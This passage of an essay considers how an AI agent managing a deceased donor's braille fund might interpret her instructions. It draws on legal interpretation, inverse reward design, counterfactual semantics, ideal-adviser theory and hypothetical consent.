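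Canale and Tuzet think the argument about what the legislators would have done decided the case, with the maxim as evidence for it. They then ask what supports that argument. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that the legislators probably never had murderers in mind. Their silence is consistent with either disinheriting Elmer or letting him inherit. Judge John Gray, who dissented, argued that disinheriting Elmer would add to the punishment he had already received, and a legislator could have thought so too.

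Canale and Tuzet argue that the answer depends on which legislature one imagines. It might be the historical body that passed the statute, a fictitious one that keeps the whole of the law consistent, or a fictitious one that avoids unjust and absurd results. Earl wrote as if he meant the historical legislature, but his arguments mostly concern the other two. He was certain about the result because it was just and fitted the rest of the law, and he offered little evidence about the New York legislators who passed the statute.

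An agent could easily make the same substitution. It might write that Ruth "would never have wanted" money to sit idle when it has established only that idle money is wasteful. Fallon quotes the legal scholar Philip Frickey's explanation that a reader who asks what reasonable people would have wanted tends to picture himself, because he is the reasonable person he knows best.

One way to catch the mistake is to imagine different evidence about the person and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose Francis had left a letter saying that Elmer should have the farm even if he killed for it. The court would almost certainly still have refused him, so its refusal rested on a limit that the law puts on everyone's wishes. Such limits are legitimate, and Ruth's agent should observe some too. But if no letter from Ruth could change the agent's conclusion about the idle money, the conclusion isn't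 based on what she wanted, and the agent should say so in its records.

### Braille, reading or schooling

Even an agent that keeps strictly to evidence about Ruth has to describe her purpose before it can serve it, and the same purpose can be described narrowly or broadly. It might have been:

- A: that blind children learn braille itself, letters they can feel under their fingers.
- B: that blind children can read, by whatever method works best for them.
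- C: that disabled children get a good schooling.

In 2030 all three called for braille lessons. In 2060, A favours teaching braille to the two children, if they accept it, and to others elsewhere. If listening to a text counts as reading it, B is largely satisfied in the town, so it favours helping blind children elsewhere, with braille or talking devices. C favours reading teachers for the town's dyslexic children.

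Lawyers call this the problem of the *level of generality*. Paul Brest, a constitutional scholar, used it in 1980 to criticize judges who claimed to follow the intentions of the framers of the US Constitution, and Dworkin made it central to his own criticism of those judges. Canale and Tuzet give the standard example. The framers of the guarantee of "equal protection of the laws" believed that racially segregated schools were compatible with it. Segregation was lawful if they intended to guarantee equality as they understood it, but not if they intended to guarantee equality itself and were wrong about what it required.

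An agent could widen Ruth's sentence in several ways. "Braille" can become "reading", "blind" can become "disabled", "children" can become "people", and "this town" can become "anywhere". If the agent may keep or widen each of these four terms, her purpose already has sixteen versions, and A, B and C are only three of them.

There may be nothing in Ruth's mind that picks out one of A, B and C. She never had to choose, because in her world the same lessons served all three. If someone had asked what she was trying to do, she could have sincerely answered "teach braille" on Monday and "help disabled children" on Tuesday. Wittgenstein remarks that it isn't always clear what to call the "point" of an order. He also says that if someone drew a sharp boundary round a loose concept of his, he could not acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one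 at all. If someone picked A, B or C as Ruth's purpose, she might likewise say that she had never meant to single one out.

Intentionalists, who hold that an instruction means what its author meant by it, can reasonably reply that although people hold several aims at once, the aims usually have an order, because people want some things for the sake of others. If Ruth wanted to fund braille only because it let children read, her reason for funding it ended once it stopped doing that. Whether that was her only reason is a fact about her in 2030, and her earlier choices may reveal it. Suppose that in 2027 she met a blind girl whose hands were too weak for braille, and paid for recorded books. On that occasion A and B called for different acts, and she chose B. An agent should search her life for occasions like this one, because they are better evidence of how she ordered her aims than any number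 of statements she made when both aims called for the same act.

The reply works only if Ruth had ranked her aims. If she never had, even an agent that knew her mind completely could not work out which aim to follow. It could still rule out many options. She certainly did not mean to fund a football club, and if she turned down every appeal from the town's special school, C looks unlikely too.

Other writers give readers a rule to follow instead of looking for a fact about the author. Canale and Tuzet report that the legal philosopher José Juan Moreso would let the wording decide. He thinks readers should look for a detailed intention when the text is detailed, and that they have more freedom when it is abstract. Ruth wrote "braille" and "this town", so Moreso's rule favors A, which keeps the money in her town. Canale and Tuzet also quote Richard Ekins, who argues that legislators choose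 both a purpose and a plan, and that the plan is what has authority. Applied to Ruth, his view lets the agent use her purpose to understand her plan, but not to replace it with a better one.

Posner shows what can go wrong when a reader ignores limits like these. A federal statute let families sue over deaths on the high seas. In 1970 the Supreme Court relied on it, among other laws, to allow a similar claim over a longshoreman's death in Florida's coastal waters. Posner complains that the Court had in effect deleted the word "High". He adds that legislators will hesitate to pass a limited law if judges treat its limits as accidents. An agent that funds braille abroad in effect deletes "of this town" from the donor's instructions, and future donors who care about their own towns may hesitate to leave similar gifts.

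But people use narrow wording for many reasons. Ruth may have named the town because she loved it, or because its children were the only blind children she knew. Moreso's rule applies equally in both cases, so it is most useful as a starting point when there is no other evidence. It also leads to the same result for the $380,000 as the literal reading. Trust law has a doctrine, cy-près, for gifts whose terms have failed, but a court applying it still has to decide how broadly to describe what the donor wanted.

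Dworkin, by contrast, argued that legislators endorse whatever principles justify their laws, and that judges should follow those principles even where the legislators themselves would have decided otherwise. If Ruth helped blind children because every child should be able to read, her principle covers dyslexic children whether or not she would have agreed to pay for them. But Dworkin defends this by appealing to democracy, and a private donor owes nobody that kind of consistency, so Ruth was free to care more about blind children than about other children.

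### A stated goal as evidence

Computer scientists faced a version of Ruth's problem when they tried to tell robots what to do. The usual method is to write a *reward function*, a formula that scores outcomes, and have the robot seek the highest score. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her formula includes no penalty for lava. When the robot comes to some lava, it drives straight into it.

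Their remedy is to treat the formula as evidence about what Alice wants, and to interpret it in the setting she had in mind when she wrote it. The robot assumes that she chose a formula that would produce good results, by her true standards, in that setting. It then works backwards with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) × P(w\*)

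Here w\* is the true goal, w̃ is the goal Alice stated, and M̃ is the setting she had in mind. Goals take the form of weights, such as minus 0.2 for each step on grass. P(w\*) is the *prior*, how probable the robot thought that goal before it saw her formula. P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) is the *likelihood*, the probability that she would have stated w̃ if w\* were her true goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot multiplies the two for every candidate goal and rescales the results to add up to 1. The likelihood itself comes from a second formula:

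P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the robot would probably score on the true goal if it pursued the stated goal in M̃. β represents how good Alice is at stating goals. If β is zero, the robot learns nothing from her formula, and the higher β is, the more the robot trusts her to have picked well.

M̃ contains no lava, so V is the same whether Alice hates lava or loves it. The robot can therefore work out that her formula gives no information about lava. The rescaling in the second formula also accounts for the goals she could have stated but didn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with ordinary conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all".

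They tested the method on small simulated maps. Alice's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The robots that took her formula literally often crossed the lava, while those that used the new method learned to avoid it, even in some versions where they had no sensor specifically for lava. The robots using the new method did worse when the software sorted every patch of ground into a familiar type before scoring it, because lava could then be mistaken for the target. Ruth's agent would make a similar mistake if it sorted every new situation into a category from 2030.

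The method also has a weakness that matters more for Ruth than for Alice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot, when unsure of its goal, choose the route that scored best under the worst plausible goal. Such a robot avoids lava, but it also avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold. How cautious it is depends on what it compares its options with. If it compares them with staying where it is, great uncertainty makes it stay put, and an agent built this way would bank Ruth's $380,000. If it compares them with what the stated goal would have produced in the original setting, uncertainty makes it look for something similar, which for Ruth means children learning braille somewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the second comparison worked best in preliminary tests, though they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

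Their main hope was that an uncertain robot would ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this into a series of questions that have the designer compare possible reward functions, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes asking the user about uncertain situations as part of the method. Ruth's agent can't ask her after 2030, but she could have used the method in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) beforehand. It lets a designer state a separate goal for each of several settings, then combines them as evidence about one true goal. Ruth could have written one instruction for a town with forty blind children, another for a town with two, and a third for a world where machines read everything aloud. She would still have missed some possibilities, but her answers would have shown how she ranked her aims.

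### What one letter can change

These systems learned from reward formulas, but the same reasoning works for a sentence in ordinary language. Suppose that before Ruth's agent reads her instruction, it gives A (braille itself) a probability of 0.2, B (reading by blind children) 0.5 and C (schooling for disabled children) 0.3. It then estimates how likely she was to write her sentence under each aim. In 2030, braille lessons were an obvious choice for someone who valued either braille or reading, so it sets the likelihood at 0.9 for both A and B. Someone who cared about all disabled children would probably have written something broader, so it sets the likelihood for C at 0.3.

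Multiplying gives 0.18, 0.45 and 0.09, which add up to 0.72. Dividing each by 0.72 gives 0.25 for A, 0.625 for B and 0.125 for C. The sentence has made C much less likely, but B is still two and a half times as likely as A. The agent cannot separate A from B by studying Ruth's words more closely, because the same act served both aims in her world.

Then the agent finds a letter from 2029 in which Ruth says she distrusts talking machines and that a child should feel the words for herself. It estimates the probability that she would have written this at 0.8 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.3 under C, and repeats the calculation.

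| Aim | Before the sentence | Likelihood of the sentence | After the sentence | Likelihood of the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: braille itself | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| B: reading by blind children | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| C: schooling for disabled children | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

A single letter has reversed the order of A and B, so misreading it could lead the agent to the wrong aim. The agent needs to interpret the letter as carefully as the instructions. Perhaps Ruth distrusted talking machines only because those of 2029 mispronounced words and broke down. If so, someone who simply wanted blind children to read might well have written the same letter. Its likelihood under B would then be far higher than 0.2, and it would hardly help the agent choose between the two aims.

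The agent can also count the same evidence more than once. One letter like this multiplies the odds of A over B by four. If Ruth sent the same complaint to three friends in one week and the agent treated the letters as independent, it would end up at about 26 to 1 in favour of A, though it would have learned little more from all three letters than from the first.

The starting probabilities matter as well. An agent that thinks hardly any donor values braille for its own sake might begin with 0.05 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.3 for C. After reading the same sentence and letter, it would arrive at 0.2, 0.65 and 0.15, and still favour B. Two honest agents could therefore read the same papers and spend the money differently.

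The best act may not be the one that best serves the most likely aim. Suppose the letters also show that Ruth named the town only because she knew its children, so the agent may consider other places. For work elsewhere, it scores braille teaching at 10 out of 10 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C, and talking devices for blind children at 0, 9 and 3. Before the agent finds the letter about machines, B is the most likely aim, and the devices serve B best. But braille teaching already has the higher expected score, 6.6 against 6.0, because it does fairly well whichever aim Ruth had. After the agent finds the letter, the expected scores are 7.9 for braille teaching and 3.4 for the devices.

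All these figures assume that Ruth had one of the three aims and that the agent doesn't know which. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method cannot be expected to work unless the candidates include something close to the true goal. The agent could add candidates, including mixtures in which Ruth cared somewhat about braille and somewhat more about reading. But if she never decided how much each mattered to her, no candidate is the true one, and a probability of 0.55 for A reflects the agent's assumptions more than Ruth's aims.

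## Asking what the person would want now

An agent must read a living principal's instructions in light of her present wishes, as the agent reasonably understands them, because she may have changed since she gave the instructions. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, discusses this duty in *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014).

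DeMott's example is the order "Buy no more horses." Suppose the principal owns a stable and gives this order in March, when all twenty stalls are full. In May she sells six horses, and a week later a dealer offers the agent a good mare at a low price. The words still forbid the purchase. But if the agent knows that she gave the order only because she had run out of room, it has some reason to think she no longer minds, but not much, because she may have sold the horses to raise money. It should therefore call her and ask. If it can't reach her and the dealer won't wait, it has to act on the most reasonable view of her wishes that its information supports. With so little information, it should probably not buy the mare.

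Present wishes can also forbid what the words allow. If she stopped buying horses because she wanted to save on feed, an agent that buys a dozen mules follows her words but goes against her wishes. She may also change her mind even if nothing else changes. Suppose the stalls are still full in May, but the agent hears her tell a neighbour that she wants another mare and will build a stall for it. What she meant in March hasn't changed, so reconstructed intent still favours refusing the dealer's offer. The present-wish reading favours accepting it, and a good agent would do so after checking that it had heard her correctly. But the agent may not substitute its judgment for hers. If she gave up buying horses on an astrologer's advice and still believes the astrologer, the agent must not buy one, even at a bargain price.

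Suppose she dies in April. In May the agent can't ring her, and she no longer has a wish that it could get right or wrong. It can only say that she *would* want the mare if she were alive, and agency law doesn't require it to act on that. Anyone who cites DeMott's account to support the present-wish reading has replaced a real wish with an imagined one, and needs a further argument that the imagined one matters.

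### Which Ruth to ask

The agent also has to decide which version of Ruth to imagine, because "What would Ruth want now?" has at least three meanings, and each can lead to a different use of the braille fund. Suppose the agent has the letter in which Ruth says she distrusts talking machines, and other letters that show she named the town only because she knew its children.

The agent might imagine Ruth as she was when she died in 2030, but told the facts of 2060, including the two children, the spoken text and the idle $380,000. This *briefed Ruth* keeps all her old opinions, including her distrust of machines, so she would probably offer the two children their lessons and spend the rest of the money on braille teaching in places with more blind children.

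Or the agent might imagine that Ruth never died. This *older Ruth* has lived through the thirty years and changed with them. Perhaps her sight failed in 2045 and she came to depend on spoken text, which worked well by then. She has watched her neighbours' dyslexic grandchildren struggle at school, and would tell the agent to hire reading teachers for the town.

The *ideal Ruth* knows every relevant fact, makes no mistakes in reasoning and has thought for as long as she needs to. She might notice that for the price of teaching one blind child to read, a surgeon abroad could save several children from going blind, and she would then pay for the operations.

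The briefed Ruth comes closest to reconstructed intent and Posner's imaginative reconstruction, but she can also give a new instruction that serves a different value she held in 2030. For example, if she loved the town library more than she cared about braille, she might give the library everything after hearing how few blind children were left.

The agent also has to decide how much to tell her. It will obviously mention the implants. It is less clear whether it should mention that most people in town now think it wrong to press a method of reading on a disabled child. This is a fact about what people think, but their reasons might change her values. The agent could even tell her that, had she lived, she would have come to rely on spoken text and like it. She might take this as news about what is good, or as a warning about what old age would have done to her judgment. If the agent tells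 her enough, she will turn into one of the other two Ruths.

The older Ruth raises a different difficulty, because the agent must first invent a life for her. If she died at 75, she would be 105 in 2060, so the agent has to suppose that she survived whatever killed her and decide whether she is still lucid. Had she lived, she would presumably have kept her $10 million and might have spent it, so the agent also has to assume that there is still a fund to ask her about. It will make many such assumptions, and few of them will come from anything Ruth wrote.

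### The trouble with perfect advisers

The ideal Ruth resembles a figure that philosophers use to explain what is good for a person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard on his stomach, while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus may not be ill, so he needn't crave clear fluids himself, but he would want Lonnie to want them. According to *ideal-adviser theories* like this one, what is good for a person is whatever such a version of that person would want for them.

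Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, applied a similar idea to machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In one example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this can give him what he wanted by handing him box B. Yudkowsky extends this correction from one belief to the whole person, whose *extrapolated volition* is roughly what they would wish if they "knew more, thought faster", and were more the person they wished to be.

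Yudkowsky was designing a goal for an extremely powerful AI system acting for all of humanity, so he added that the system should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. That part doesn't apply to Ruth, who is one person, but his warnings about extrapolating anyone's wishes are useful to her agent. The result may have "spread", meaning that it is unpredictable and small differences in method could change it. It may have "muddle", when the person's wishes contradict one another. It may also have great "distance", which Yudkowsky measures by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Ruth in 2030 would understand the eye operations in one sentence, even if she disagreed. If her agent concluded that the ideal Ruth would spend the money on shrimp welfare, she might need years of philosophy to see why.

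In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that a fully informed adviser could compare the lives a person might lead. The adviser would have to know what each life is like from the inside, but some lives can only be experienced by someone who doesn't know about others. For example, nobody who remembers a hundred lives outside a closed religious community can share the outlook of a woman who has spent her whole life in one. Even if the adviser lived each life in turn, forgetting the previous one, and recovered all the memories at the end, Sobel sees no reason to trust her preferences. They might depend on the order of the lives or on the shock of remembering them all at once. She might also see her original life as most of us would see life after severe brain damage, and wish for it to end. An ideal Ruth who had lived all these lives might think reading too trivial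 to fund.

Connie Rosati objects, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), that what people can take in depends on their character. A restless person can read about a contemplative life, but to know what it is like she would have to become less restless. To make Ruth fully informed, then, the agent would have to imagine her with traits she never had. Even if one person could have all these traits, Ruth could fairly ask why that person's opinions should count as advice from herself.

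Defenders of ideal advisers can propose a more modest version, in which the adviser has only the information that bears on the choice, and only as much of it as the person could absorb. Lonnie, for example, needs just one fact about milk and dehydration, and he can learn it without becoming anyone else. Both objections are much weaker against this version. For Ruth, though, the adviser would again be the Ruth of 2030, but well briefed. Another problem is that Lonnie-Plus tells us what is good for Lonnie, who is about to drink something, whereas Ruth is dead and the fund is for other people. Her agent could have a perfect adviser on what was good for her and still not know how to spend it.

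### When "she would want" is true

Once the agent has settled on one of the three Ruths, it faces the problem of whether a claim about what she would want can be true at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) introduces the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. It seems true that an unstruck match would have lit if someone had struck it. That assumes the match was dry and the room had oxygen, so we keep those facts fixed when we imagine striking it. But we can't keep all the facts fixed, because one of them is that the match didn't light. Goodman proposed keeping the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, but then saw that this explains one counterfactual by means of another.

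The most popular solution comes from two philosophers, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed it separately around 1970. They speak of *possible worlds*, complete ways that things might have been, and rank them by how close they are to the actual world. Lewis measured closeness by similarity. In its simple form, the rule is:

"If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in all the closest worlds in which A holds.

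In the closest worlds where someone strikes the match, the room still contains oxygen, and the match lights. Worlds where a wizard has enchanted the match against burning are much further from ours, so they don't count.

Adding detail to the "if" can reverse the answer, because it changes which worlds are closest. If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race. If I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would have lost, but if I also had only snails to race against, I would have won. Similarly, the agent might be right that Ruth would want to hire reading teachers. If she had also seen the local teachers' poor results, she might not want to, but if better teachers had then applied, she might want to again. So if the agent works out in 2050 what Ruth would want, it has to check what has changed before reusing the answer in 2060.

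Similarity also depends on what one compares. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a famous pair of examples about Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War:

- If Caesar had been in command, he would have used the atom bomb.
- If Caesar had been in command, he would have used catapults.

When we are discussing Caesar's ruthlessness, it sounds right to say he would have used the bomb, since we keep his character and give him modern weapons. When we are discussing the weapons he knew, it sounds right to say he would have used catapults. Most philosophers conclude that context helps determine which worlds count as close. Quine, however, thought that such pairs cast doubt on the whole project of a systematic theory of counterfactuals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*.

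Ruth's agent faces the same choice. If it keeps fixed her wish to help blind children and imagines her learning about new methods, she may choose the eye operations. If it keeps fixed her attachment to braille, she would order more braille primers. In a conversation about Caesar, speakers choose what to keep fixed according to their interests, and listeners usually go along. Ruth's agent is asking the question itself, so it could choose according to its own interests without anybody noticing. Before it asks what Ruth would want, it should write down which facts about her it is keeping fixed and why.

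Even with a fixed standard of similarity, two possible worlds can be equally close to ours. Canale and Tuzet use another of Quine's examples, about the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian or Verdi French? A world where both are Italian seems no closer to ours than one where both are French. On Lewis's theory, it is false that both would have been Italian and false that both would have been French, though each *might* have happened. Stalnaker's theory assumes that one world is closest, but where nothing settles which, he treats both claims as neither true nor false. Under both theories, nobody can truly say which would have happened.

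The older Ruth might have lost her sight in 2045 and learned to love spoken text. Or her favourite niece might have become a braille teacher, and Ruth might have supported her work to the end. If neither life is closer to what actually happened, it isn't true that Ruth would want to keep funding braille, or that she would want to stop. She might want either. The agent's uncertainty would then not come from missing letters, so finding more of them might not help.

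On Lewis's full account, a counterfactual is also true if its "if" part holds in no possible world. So if the critics of ideal advisers are right that a fully informed Ruth is impossible, it is true both that she would fund braille and that she would fund a football club. Some philosophers reject this part of the theory, but they would still have to explain how to choose among the impossible versions of her.

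### Stoljar's case against imagined intentions

Natalie Stoljar's *Counterfactuals in Interpretation* (1998) uses these ties to argue against intentionalism about legal texts. Authors' real intentions are often vague, conflicting or impossible to discover, so intentionalists fall back on what the author would have intended if she had considered the case. But such counterfactuals are vague too, and when two worlds are equally similar to ours and the author decides differently in each, there is no fact about what she would have decided. This is a problem for intentionalists because they need the counterfactual where the author left no answer, which is where it is most likely to fail. If it fails and the reader gives an answer anyway, that answer must come from somewhere other than the author.

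The best reply is that some counterfactuals have no answer, but this doesn't undermine the rest. Canale and Tuzet cite the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who observes that we are almost sure some claims about hypothetical intentions are true, almost sure others are false, and hesitant about the remainder. To judge what a historical lawmaker would have intended, Canale and Tuzet compare possible worlds with the actual one only by features that could have affected the lawmaker's intention. A claim about that intention supports a judge's decision if the lawmaker decides the same way in *all* the closest worlds. Otherwise, the claim isn't necessarily false, but it doesn't give the judge an adequate reason for the decision.

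This test works reasonably well for the braille fund. A new bridge in Ruth's town in 2060 wouldn't affect her wishes about blind children, so the agent can ignore it. In every close world she cares about those children and has no interest in football, so the agent can truly say that she wouldn't want the money to buy a stadium. It can probably also say that the briefed Ruth wouldn't want $380,000 to sit idle every year, provided it relies on her letters and other gifts, not on its own dislike of waste.

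The reply works less well as the imagined Ruth moves further from the real one. Canale and Tuzet quote the philosopher Timothy Williamson's suggestion that people may judge counterfactuals more reliably when those counterfactuals depart only slightly from the actual world. Briefing Ruth in 2030 is a small departure, but if she had lived thirty more years, she could have lived thousands of different lives, many of which would affect her opinions about blindness and charity. Restricting the comparison to relevant features rules out few of these lives, so Stoljar's objection is often right for the older Ruth.

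Probabilities are unlikely to help an agent get around the ties unless it has good data on how people like Ruth change over thirty years. If a fair coin stays in someone's pocket all day, most people will say it had a 50 per cent chance of landing heads if tossed, even though no toss settled the matter. That figure rests on long experience with coins. The agent could likewise say there is a 60 per cent chance that Ruth would have come round to spoken text, but Ruth had only one life, and without such data the figure mostly describes the lives the agent happened to imagine.

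### Does respect require it?

Many people would still feel that ignoring what Ruth would want today is a way of ignoring Ruth. Their thought can be set out as an argument:

1. To respect someone in a matter that is hers to decide, we should do what she wants.
2. What counts is what she wants when we act, not what she wanted earlier.
3. If we can't ask her, what she would want stands in for what she wants.
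4. There is a fact about what Ruth would want in 2060, and her agent can find it out.
5. So, to respect Ruth in 2060, her agent should do what she would want then.

Premise 1 is roughly right for the living, though people can want something without having decided on it. I may want you to have my old bicycle, but you shouldn't take it until I give it to you. Respecting people's authority over their own affairs mainly means respecting their decisions. Ruth made one decision about this money, in 2030, and none in 2060.

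The horse example shows why premise 2 is plausible, but the stable owner had a new wish to replace the old one. The example doesn't show that a wish expires when the person dies without a new wish to replace it. Premise 4 is true of some claims and false of others, as Stoljar's ties show, and it also depends on how well anyone can predict another person's wishes. The rest of the argument depends on premise 3, which faces an old objection.

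Ronald Dworkin raised the objection against the political philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that the principles of justice are the ones people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, applies the point to consent. If you use my property with my permission, I have no complaint. But permission works because somebody gives it, so if I never did, it is hard to see how it helps that I would have, just as you don't get a medal for a race you would have won.

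Enoch nevertheless defends hypothetical consent in some cases. An unconscious patient arrives at a hospital and needs a blood transfusion, which normally requires her consent. She would consent if she were awake, and this seems to help make the transfusion permissible. Now suppose a second unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist who firmly rejects transfusions on religious grounds, and that survival would be just as good for her. Enoch isn't sure that the doctor must let her die, but he is sure there is some moral difference between the patients. Neither has said anything, so the difference seems to lie in what each would say.

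Enoch then considers a second objection, that the imagined consent adds nothing to the explanation of why the doctor may go ahead. The first patient would consent because she wants to live, has a family, and has a philosophy paper to finish. If those reasons explain why she would consent, and her hypothetical consent explains why the doctor may go ahead, then her reasons explain it on their own, and the consent is unnecessary. Enoch accepts that the explanation runs from her reasons through her consent, but denies that this makes the consent unnecessary. He compares it to chemistry. Several physical structures could make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist explaining what the substance does in a cell may need to know only that it dissolves. Similarly, a doctor may need to know only that the patient would agree, whether from fear of death or love of her children.

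Something similar could help Ruth's agent. It might not need to decide whether her true aim was braille, reading or schooling if the briefed Ruth would approve braille teaching abroad under any of them. But Enoch warns that his reply may fail when the person is imagined to be *rational*, because asking what a rational citizen would agree to is close to asking what there is good reason to agree to. The ideal Ruth has the same weakness. If she would fund eye operations simply because they do the most good, the agent could fund them for that reason without considering Ruth at all. It would then be acting in her name on its own view of what is best.

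In his final position, Enoch distinguishes two things that people value as autonomy. *Sovereignty* is the authority to decide about one's own life, and *nonalienation* is the fit between one's life and one's deep commitments. He argues that hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. The Christian Scientist has made no decision in the hospital for a transfusion to overrule, but a transfusion would still force on her something her deepest convictions reject.

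In the case of the braille fund, this supports only part of premise 3. Ruth's agent has a reason not to do in her name what she would have found repugnant, even if her words allow it, but it doesn't gain the authority that a new order from her would have given it. The commitments that matter are also ones she really had, which is a reason to ask what the briefed Ruth would want rather than the older one. Suppose the doctor knew that the Christian Scientist would leave her church if she lived another ten years. It would be odd to tell her that this settles the matter because her future self agrees with the doctor. Appealing to an older Ruth is even harder to justify, because the Christian Scientist might at least live to hold the new opinion, while Ruth is already dead.

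Another of Enoch's cases is closer to what the briefed Ruth can justify. A man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unstable, and you share no language with him. You hold him back despite his active refusal, because he would agree if he knew about the bridge. Ruth also made a choice based on a false belief, that the town would go on having plenty of blind children. But an interpreter will soon arrive at the bridge, and then the man can tell you if he knew the risk and wanted to cross anyway. No one will arrive to speak for Ruth, however long her agent holds back the money.

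### Changes of mind without reasons

Imagining an older Ruth has another problem, because people also change their minds for reasons other than learning something. Suppose that giving to blind people became unfashionable around 2040, and all Ruth's friends moved their donations to ocean charities. She had always liked to do what her friends did, so she would have moved hers too. Or suppose that by 2055 she would have been so tired of letters about the fund that she would have signed whatever her nephew put in front of her. If the agent asks only what she would want in 2060, it would have to close the fund in both cases.

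While Ruth was alive, her agent would have had to respect such decisions, provided she was competent and her nephew wasn't coercing her. People are entitled to follow fashions and to get tired because the decision is theirs. But the older Ruth is imagined and has made no decision. Her weariness gives the agent no authority to abandon her project, and it doesn't reflect any wisdom that could justify doing so anyway. The agent therefore wouldn't be respecting Ruth if it abandoned the project for that reason.

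One fix is to count only the changes Ruth would have made for good reasons, but then the agent must decide which reasons are good, and it starts to turn the older Ruth into the ideal one. It is also not always clear whether a change has a reason behind it. If Ruth had come to like spoken text because her friends did, she might have been following a fashion, or she might have learned from people whose judgment she trusted. People also adjust their wishes to what they can get. If the last braille teacher in the region had retired in 2050, Ruth might have decided that braille had never been so important. Philosophers call the result an *adaptive preference*. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses such preferences as part of a puzzle about actual consent, which is extremely important and yet often suspect. If it is sometimes reasonable to doubt consent that a living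 person has actually given, an agent should be even more careful about consent it has only imagined.

Ruth could have given the present-wish reading much of the authority it lacks by adding in 2030, "If things change, do what I would want." Her agent would then be carrying out a decision she had actually made, and Dworkin's objection would no longer apply. Even then, she should have said which Ruth she meant. Someone might choose her older self if she fears her own stubbornness, or the woman she was when she signed if she fears that age would make her easy to push around. If Ruth didn't say, the briefed Ruth is the safest guess, because the agent has to invent the least about her.

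## How accurately a person's wishes can be predicted

An instruction to "do what I would want" helps only if the agent can work out what that is. Ruth could have let the agent practise predicting her wishes while she was alive. *ZombAIs* (Schafer, 2010) suggests that people train a computer system on their own values, correct its mistakes for as long as they like, and have it help interpret their wills after they die.

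In Schafer's example, a man leaves his property to "my grandchildren" without knowing that his son has a child outside marriage. Normally a judge would have to guess whether he meant to include that child. Schafer's system would have asked the man beforehand whether nature matters more than nurture, whether he would save a relative or a friend from a burning building, and many other questions. It would then have answered new questions on his behalf while he graded its answers, until he thought it good enough to represent him. Schafer compares this to dictation software trained by one speaker, which can recognize far more words than a telephone system that has to understand every caller.

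Schafer would count the system a success if it predicted how its owner would reinterpret his own words in new circumstances better than a third party could, such as a judge who never knew him and has only the text of the will. Ruth could have run this test herself by inventing fifty cases, having the system and a lawyer who had never met her predict her answers, and counting who got more right. This is a low bar, because a stranger with one sentence to go on may do little better than chance. Trust law may also demand more certainty before anyone departs from the words.

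Schafer himself raises the main objection to his system, which is that it assumes a person's values stay fixed while circumstances change. He calls this assumption "highly unrealistic", as anyone can confirm by remembering the ideals of their youth. At best, then, the system would predict the wishes of the briefed Ruth, who keeps her opinions of 2030.

### What relatives get right

When patients can't speak for themselves, most US states tell doctors to ask a surrogate, usually a close relative or someone the patient chose, what the patient would have decided. Researchers test surrogates' accuracy by describing an imaginary illness to someone who can still answer, asking which treatments they would want, and separately asking the surrogate to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates,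 and found that the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time.

That figure means little without a comparison. If 70 per cent of patients want a treatment, someone who knows nothing about them can say "yes" every time and be right 70 per cent of the time. A later study, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatments for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96 per cent of the time. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so saying "yes" for everybody would have been right slightly more often. When the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, surrogates were right 87 per cent of the time, and saying "no" to the procedure for everybody would have been right 90.5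 per cent of the time.

Statisticians allow for lopsided answers with a measure called kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

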